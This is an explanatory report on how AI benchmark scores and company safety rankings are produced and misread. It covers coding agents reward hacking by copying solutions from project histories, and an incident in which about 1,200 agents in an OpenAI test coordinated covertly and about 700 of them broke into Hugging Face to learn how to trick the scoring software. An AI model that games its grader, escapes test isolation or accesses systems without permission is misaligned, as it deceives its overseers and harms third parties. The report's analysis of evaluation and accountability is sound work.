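Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives a much higher rate for a later model, Opus 4.8. An audit by Cursor, which sells coding agents, found that the model had retrieved the solution in 63% of its successful runs. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

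Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, compared several generations of models. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing run was a violation.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
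| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

A model that copies an answer may have been able to solve the task without it. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5 had exploited, at least 20 of them without a violation. Violations fell sharply, but some of the fall may reflect stricter test conditions rather than better-behaved models, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the project history or the internet.

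Datacurve publishes a rival benchmark, Cursor sells a competing product and Scale AI has its own test to defend. All three found copying on a large scale, so it almost certainly happened. The rates are much less certain, because the companies tested different models under different conditions and counted different things.

In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

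Copying may explain only part of this change, since DeepSWE has different tasks and many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the removal but gives no reason, so a buyer who had chosen an agent from the May ranking would not have learned there that copied answers may have affected that ranking.

### Scores that came down

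The developer of IQuest-Coder, an open-source coding model, claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, slightly above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best score in early 2026. Wang and colleagues report that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* page lists a score of 76.2%. If this lower figure comes from a new run without access to the answers, the score fell by only about 5 points, although the copied answers had accounted for about 20. The model could therefore solve most of those tasks without copying, but its score would have been below the 80.9% that OpenAI cited.

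Terminal-Bench has the best-documented case of a publisher cutting scores. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes reward hacking by a model from cheating by the people who submit it. The publisher removed an agent by OpenBlock because its software contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. It also removed an agent by QuantFlow, which had uploaded the test files with its agent. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the publisher invited the company to resubmit. Another agent, ForgeCode, repeatedly fetched solutions from the internet during the test, so the publisher changed the scores of those runs to zero.

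Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every passing run. An AI judge reviews the records, and submitters can challenge its findings. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because submitters have to explain their results to someone who can impose a consequence. But submitters have no comparable power over the publisher, which had left the test open to the internet.

### Who could have caught it

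Wang and colleagues want publishers to secure their tests before release, and offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Some checks take little work. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that does nothing could pass τ-bench, an agent benchmark. A trial with such an agent would have exposed the flaw. Removing the official solutions from the test computer is also straightforward. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that Epoch deletes the later project history and blocks internet access when it runs that benchmark. The Center for AI Safety made similar repairs to its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official copies, which the publisher could have repaired once for everyone, may remain vulnerable.

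In the publisher's defence, a weakness can seem harmless until models can exploit it. A trial of SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.1 would have found violations on 2 of 104 tasks. That is a good excuse for missing an obscure flaw, though a poor one when the publisher has left the answers on the test computer. Blocking the route an agent used may not be enough to repair a task. Luo and colleagues found that the same answers could remain available by another route, and they had to run fresh agents on each repaired task to check. If a repair changes the test conditions, the publisher or developers must also rerun every model they want to compare. Terminal-Bench says it now numbers its versions to show whether an update requires new runs or only new grading.

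A developer controls its agent's training and has the model's written reasoning, which often shows whether a shortcut was deliberate. This weakens the objection that the agent only did what the test allowed. But a developer that discourages shortcuts can lower its agent's score. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. As long as a benchmark gives full credit for copied answers, a developer that trains its model not to copy them risks looking worse than its rivals.

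An organisation that reports a score can check the records of the agent's runs, if it has them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that these records include the agent's submission, its reasoning and the grader's decision. Few organisations could pay people to read hundreds of long records, but AI judges make the work affordable. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks three times for each agent, so it has at most 198 passing runs per agent to review. It added this check in August 2026, and now scores passes gained through exploits as zero and publishes how often they occur.

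AI judges and people both make mistakes. Two of Scale AI's researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs and disagreed about whether five of the passes were legitimate, which is a good reason to let submitters appeal. Journalists and buyers usually can't check the scores in a launch announcement this way, because the developer keeps the records.

The publisher of SWE-Bench Pro could have fixed the benchmark's weakness most easily, so it bears the most responsibility for it. Developers and ranking firms share responsibility for the scores they published without checking the records, especially after Datacurve made the problem public.

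### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent looking for a way around a test can also harm people who have no part in the test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI used such tests to decide what safeguards its models would need on release, and ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

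METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents' written reasoning suggests that their main aim was to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

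Some of ExploitGym's tasks were accidentally impossible, which contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. They carried on because they assumed the scoring software would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone, and OpenAI would have counted those passes as evidence of hacking skill.

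Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. The company was not running the test that led to the attack, but it had to rebuild the affected computers, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets.

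Responsibility is easier to assign here than with SWE-Bench Pro. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in how OpenAI deployed their test, according to a correction by Hugging Face that Dubach relays. OpenAI trained the models, chose the conditions and ran the test. It acknowledges that it was not monitoring the models' reasoning during this evaluation, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test computers and made monitoring compulsory when it tests its stronger models with tools. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

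The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators spent a total of six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long records. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models. Wijk and colleagues say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that companies should have to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

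The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Because the attack began during an evaluation, OpenAI might not have had to report it.

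## How correct scores are misread

People can misread a benchmark's scores even when its tasks are sound and its participants are honest. They may mistake a chance difference between two models for a real one, or compare results from tests run under different conditions. They may also assume that a model that passes a test of some kind of work can do that work.

### Chance

A benchmark with 500 tasks contains only a sample of the many similar tasks it could have included. A model that scores 80% on them might have scored 78% or 83% on another 500. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). In this example, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

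This formula treats the tasks as independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 projects, and a model that handles one project's code well will tend to do well on all of that project's tasks. The real margin of error is therefore probably wider than the formula gives.

Suppose a second model scores 82%. If the two models had taken separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and two equally good models would score at least two points apart more than 40% of the time. Usually both models take the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. The second model solved ten more tasks than the first. If it solved 30 that the first failed and failed 20 that the first solved, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. If those numbers were 15 and 5, it would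 happen only about 4% of the time. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the gap is weak or fairly good evidence that the second model is better.

Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Averaging scores over several runs reduces this source of luck, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes testing OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random a model's answers are). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error is about three points, and Epoch saw a similar spread without changing anything. It concluded that the differences were not statistically significant, meaning they could be due to chance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using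 them anyway* reported that scores varied over the same range "depending on configuration" but left out Epoch's conclusion.

### Test conditions

Other differences in Epoch's tests of 2025 models were too large to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The interface used to connect to a model can matter as much. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

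Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight model, and some of their services are less reliable than others. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 of these companies. The model scored around 80% through the best service and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder. Some services returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores. A score of 40% in this experiment therefore reflects the reliability of the service more than the ability of GLM-4.6.

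Newer models had more of these problems, which is unfortunate because people most want independent scores at launch. But Epoch found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores matched independent results, so a careful tester can get a reliable number on a simple test.

Testers sometimes leave out tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from about 67% to 71% on the full set.

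### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test in one setup and 70.3% in another.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, covers the previous model and explains the two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

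Astra scored 70.3% when it played under the same conditions as its rivals and 100% when it used memory tools that OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI offers these tools to any programmer, so a customer who builds a product with them has good reason to care about the higher score.

Both figures depend on the setup as well as the model. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum reasoning. Memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning. OpenAI had already argued in July 2026 that the standard setup held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first.

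Two more models have scores in both setups. Claude Fable 5.2's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and was presumably achieved in the adapted setup. The other figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable scores highest in the standard setup and Astra in the adapted one, but the adapted scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models. The standard scores are more useful for ranking, provided the reader wants to know how models perform without their usual memory.

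When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many news stories compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed this comparison. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows a large improvement over Sol.

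### From a score to a claim about work

A high coding score shows that a model can do a programmer's job only if the test's tasks resemble the job and the scoring covers what an employer cares about. Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures the quality people use it to judge. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning, where beating the best score on a benchmark has become the main way to justify a new method.

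Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes by five AI models. They also reviewed the original human changes, since a strict maintainer might reject those too. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI changes that passed the tests. The study covers only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe current models.

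The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence based on Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize declined to call Astra generally intelligent, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't. The claim that Astra beat people also needs qualification. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for members of the public who finished the level, so Astra outperformed a typical successful player rather than an expert.

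### From a score to a claim about safety

Safety claims are harder to support because they often concern rare events. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a test. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The 99% score is correct, but it is a poor reason to call the model safe against a persistent attacker.

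A correct score can also mislead if its name is too broad. On a benchmark called GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for "alignment", four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) relays this result in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* but considers the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it seems to pursue whatever an AI grader will reward. The score and his judgement can both be right, because asking permission is good behaviour but only a small part of what people mean by alignment.

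The choice of setup matters even more in safety tests. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available products for finding out what models can do. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs to test with the strongest setup an attacker could build. With something like ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, it could have missed more than a third of what GPT-6 Astra could do with better memory.

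### Merged indexes and changed versions

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which it revises often. In November, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported a score of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That score comes from version 5.0.1 of the index, on which the older GPT-6 Astra scores about 57, so the improvement is about five points. Readers could mistake it for one point if they compare the 62 with the 61 that The Next Web reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, which came from a different version.

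A combined score can also hide changes that matter to particular buyers. GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, but its hallucination rate on one test had fallen from 92% to 51%. It had improved at long office projects but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. A bank or consultancy that checked only the combined score would have missed the changes relevant to its work.

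Individual benchmarks change too, often under the same name. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the test a new version number and removed older results from its default graph. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic also changed its testing method with nearly every release after Claude 3.7. It tested Claude 3.7 on 489 tasks with a planning tool, Claude 4 on all 500 without it, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on and results averaged over 25 trials. A trend line through these scores would reflect changes in testing methods as well as progress in the models.

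### Hardt's case for rankings

In the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that people have trusted models' accuracy scores when they should have trusted the rankings. In image recognition, a model's accuracy on one dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly agreed with those on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to be as different from ImageNet as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

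This evidence is impressive, but it comes from models that were all trained on the same data. Developers of language models use different data and rarely disclose it, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who prepared better for an exam. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it, but outsiders can do this only if the developer permits further training.

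When an index ranks models by their average place across several tasks, adding weak models can change which model leads, a problem Hardt takes from voting theory. For example, if model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, A leads. Two weak models then join the index. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B still wins. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67. B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but gives the most influence to tasks with widely spread scores.

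Rankings on FrontierMath stayed similar when Epoch's corrections raised the scores, as one would expect from Hardt's argument. But on ARC-AGI-3, moving from the standard to the adapted setup raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and Claude Fable 5.2's by 17, turning a clear ranking into a near tie. Fable 5.2's lead on the Intelligence Index also depends on its reasoning setting. It is ahead at the maximum, but one step lower it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, according to Mowshowitz.

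Hardt's argument holds best when a change affects all models similarly. Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show whether a model is good enough to work unsupervised or too dangerous to release. The best of ten models may be too unreliable for a hospital, and even the worst may be able to help someone build a weapon. Safety frameworks need absolute measurements, and Hardt considers benchmarks less dependable for those than for rankings.

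### Who should have prevented the mistake

A publisher that omits error margins bears most of the blame when readers take a two-point lead seriously. It has the per-task results needed for a proper comparison and can calculate the margin with little effort. Arena prints margins beside its scores, so other publishers should be able to do the same.

ARC Prize did more than most publishers to prevent misreading. It published GPT-6 Astra's scores from both setups on launch day, with the costs, and explained the difference. But its results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, and only the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that scores can come from either setup. Labeling each score with its setup would help more than an explanation on another page.

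Developers may reasonably show what their model can do in its best setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark never measures the model alone, and ARC Prize's response that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. A developer that uses its own setup should therefore say so next to the score. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the setup. OpenAI knew, or could easily have found out, that the standard result was much lower, so it shares responsibility for the headlines.

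The settings chosen for a rival's model can also make a comparison flattering. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one. The maximum setting helps Fable on quality but makes it look very expensive, so the 5% figure doesn't apply to a buyer who would never use that setting.

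Some figures change after people have quoted them. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's September announcement and found five altered results. One was the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI attributed such differences to noise of a few points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks late changes are normal, but suggested requiring companies to say what changed when they revise a published figure.

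Readers are responsible for what they could have checked. A journalist can ask whether two scores come from the same setup, and a company about to spend millions on a model can first test it on its own work. A member of the public who reads "99.9%" in a newspaper can do neither and depends on the people who passed the number along.

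## How safety rankings of companies are made and where they can go wrong

Safety rankings of companies are harder to check than benchmark scores because they depend largely on judgements about documents and have no answer key. The Future of Life Institute at least publishes the evidence its reviewers used for the AI Safety Index, so outsiders can see much of how the reviewers got from the evidence to the grades.

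### From 37 indicators to one letter

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator covers rewards for outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards, and another results on a particular safety benchmark. The evidence came from company documents, outside tests, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

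Seven reviewers, including computer scientists and governance specialists, then gave each company letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute described what each letter meant but set no weights for the indicators. One reviewer could therefore base a grade for current harms mainly on benchmark scores and another mainly on lawsuits. The institute wanted reviewers to emphasise what they considered most critical, but acknowledges that this makes grading less consistent.

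A B counts as 3.0, a B− as 2.7 and a C+ as 2.3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
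| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute appears to round scores down to the lower letter grade. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points, xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The scorecard shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is listed as a C+ in the report's text.

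One reviewer could have prevented OpenAI's drop by giving it a B instead of a C in a single domain. If five reviewers graded that domain, the change would have raised OpenAI's average there by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.03, enough for a C+.

### What the averages depend on

The existential-safety domain covers how well companies are preparing for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. A buyer who cares only about current products might want to leave it out. Anthropic's six domain scores average 2.66, so they add up to 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety means a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so the other five average between 2.85 and 2.93. Without this domain, Anthropic would get a B−, OpenAI would rise to a C+, and Google DeepMind would keep its C.

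Removing the domain on existential risk would barely change the order of the companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places, but the others would stay where they are. The letter grades reported in headlines depend more on the domain. The institute includes it because leading researchers consider planning for existential risk urgent and the main governance frameworks don't explicitly cover such planning.

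Averaging in two stages also gives some reviewers more influence than others. If three people grade one domain and six grade another, each of the three determines 1/18 of a company's overall score and each of the six only 1/36.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank, but it also hides disagreement, because two As and two Fs average 2.0, just as four Cs do. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

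A company's grade can also change between editions even if its conduct hasn't, because the indicators and the review panel can change. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. A reviewer also joined the panel.

### How an error would travel

The index relies on several other measurements, including Arena's. The institute chose companies partly by Arena's rankings from 11 April, along with evidence of continued investment and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one company. An inflated Arena score could therefore bring a company into the index, where it might get an F, while a company slightly further from the frontier would not be graded.

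Errors in safety benchmarks can affect the grades more directly. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are third-party benchmarks or collections of them. One is HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.75 and 0.94 on four of the tests but 0.00 on BBQ, which tests for social bias. BBQ gives credit only for answers that exactly match the key, so a model that writes its answers in an unexpected format can fail every question. A format problem is a more likely explanation for the zero than a leading model choosing the wrong answer every time.

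The reviewers' grading sheet lists Google's average on HELM Safety as 0.87, which leaves out its score of zero on one of the five tests. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Google from joint fourth to seventh among the eight companies with scores. Another sheet lists Google's average on AIR-Bench as 0.77, although its scores in the four risk areas shown range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so at least one of these figures is presumably wrong.

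Because the grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer marked Google down for the zero or was misled by an average. Google's overall score is 2.01, only just above a C−. If every reviewer lowered its grade for current harms by one step, that score would fall by about 0.05, which could lower its letter grade. To correct such an error fully, Stanford would have to fix its test, the institute would have to update its sheet and the reviewers would have to reconsider their grades, though newspaper reports would still show the old letter grade.

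The sheets also had no results for Meta's newest model on any of the four benchmark indicators, so reviewers had to grade Meta on current harms using other evidence. The evidence on xAI mixes three versions of Grok: 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. A company's grade may therefore not describe any single model that a customer could use.

The institute also took the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI shared its underlying evidence too, but the institute's reviewers did all the grading. If SaferAI had missed a commitment in a company's framework, the reviewers might have missed it too. Agreement between SaferAI and the index about a company therefore doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

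### Unverified claims

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Its grading sheets list Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their safety frameworks, and Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey response. Because the institute has no power to inspect companies, the realistic alternative would be to ignore such claims. It does use investigative journalism to find practices that companies have kept quiet.

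Companies can benefit from saying nothing when reviewers depend on what they disclose. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external safety tests relate to internal use of its models. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now advises OpenAI to assess these risks earlier. Companies that said nothing avoided this criticism. It can't have lowered OpenAI's score much, since OpenAI still came first in risk assessment.

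The indicator for whistleblowing culture has a similar problem. Its notes list few public leaks as good practice, on the theory that a healthy company resolves concerns internally, but a company that frightens its employees into silence would also have few. The sheets partly compensate by recording lawsuits, dismissals and agreements not to criticise the company, but these too become known only if someone speaks up. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for which they had no whistleblowing policy and no known case of retaliation.

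### Disclosure and the institute's own causes

Information sharing is one of the six domains, so it counts as much as current harms. A company earns credit for publishing its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model, even if those instructions do little for safety. The institute reasons that outside experts must see such material to check a company's claims. It also concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice.

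Without this domain, Anthropic would score about 2.5 and Google DeepMind about 1.8, but the order of the companies would again barely change. Companies that disclose more also did better in the other domains. This may be because they are safer, or because the reviewers had more good things to read about them.

Chinese companies may be at a disadvantage because they have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute notes that binding rules, technical standards and even draft regulations shape their conduct. It sensibly gave reviewers a summary of these rules in each domain, but reviewers could decide how much allowance to make.

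One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The survey fills gaps in public information about topics like whistleblowing and external testing, so the institute has good reason to encourage answers. But a company that answers gets credit for replying and can benefit again if its answers improve its grades elsewhere. If the ten indicators counted equally, full credit for replying instead of none would add 4.0/10/6, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score, which would have been enough to raise xAI from an F to a D−.

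The four companies that didn't reply finished in the last four places. Meta replied this time, after not replying for the previous edition, and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped replying and fell from fourth to seventh. Whether a company replied probably doesn't explain all of this, because Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors.

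Another indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute recruited well-known people to sign. The institute is therefore grading companies partly on their support for its own campaign, and the indicator's description doesn't mention the connection. A company can also oppose a ban and still take good precautions, though the institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if its leaders sign.

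This indicator probably had little effect. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai got a D for information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ with signatures from six employees and none from its leadership. Credit for signing could still have decided fifth place, which Z.ai holds by 0.01.

The choice of reviewers is a related concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. A panel more sceptical of catastrophic risk might have given higher grades for existential safety, but Mistral would probably still have received a poor grade for its safety framework because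 it doesn't have one.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI uses a narrower method that is much easier to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

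Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying would not get them near 100%, because the standard is deliberately more demanding than anything the industry has done.

The index gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, using indicators from the same organisation. Readers would think the framework was fairly good if they saw only the B−, but terrible if they saw only the 34%. Part of the difference may be because Stelling and colleagues assessed an older version. But the institute's reviewers criticised the newer version for weakening a commitment to pause, so the change of version is unlikely to explain the better result. The results differ mainly because the two raters expect different things of a company.

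The SaferAI team publishes a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact sentence that the team missed or misread. The team also rescored companies that updated their frameworks during the study, but its account of the scoring process doesn't mention a chance for companies to reply before publication. For the index, the institute collects survey answers before grading, but it doesn't describe a step in which companies check the evidence sheets. A company is therefore likely to find an error in the index only after its grade is public.

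Stelling and colleagues assess what companies promise, not whether the promises are good or kept. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. A careful company that publishes little could also score below a careless one with a well-written document. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say that only independent audits could distinguish these cases.

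### Transparency scores and direct tests

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this difficulty because it is presented as a measure of transparency rather than safety. It scores developers on whether they disclose certain kinds of information, so a high score doesn't show that a company is safe. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that, by the index's measure, developers became less transparent after an initial improvement.

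A third approach is to test models directly. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker Nvidia. One measures how often AI agents cheat instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

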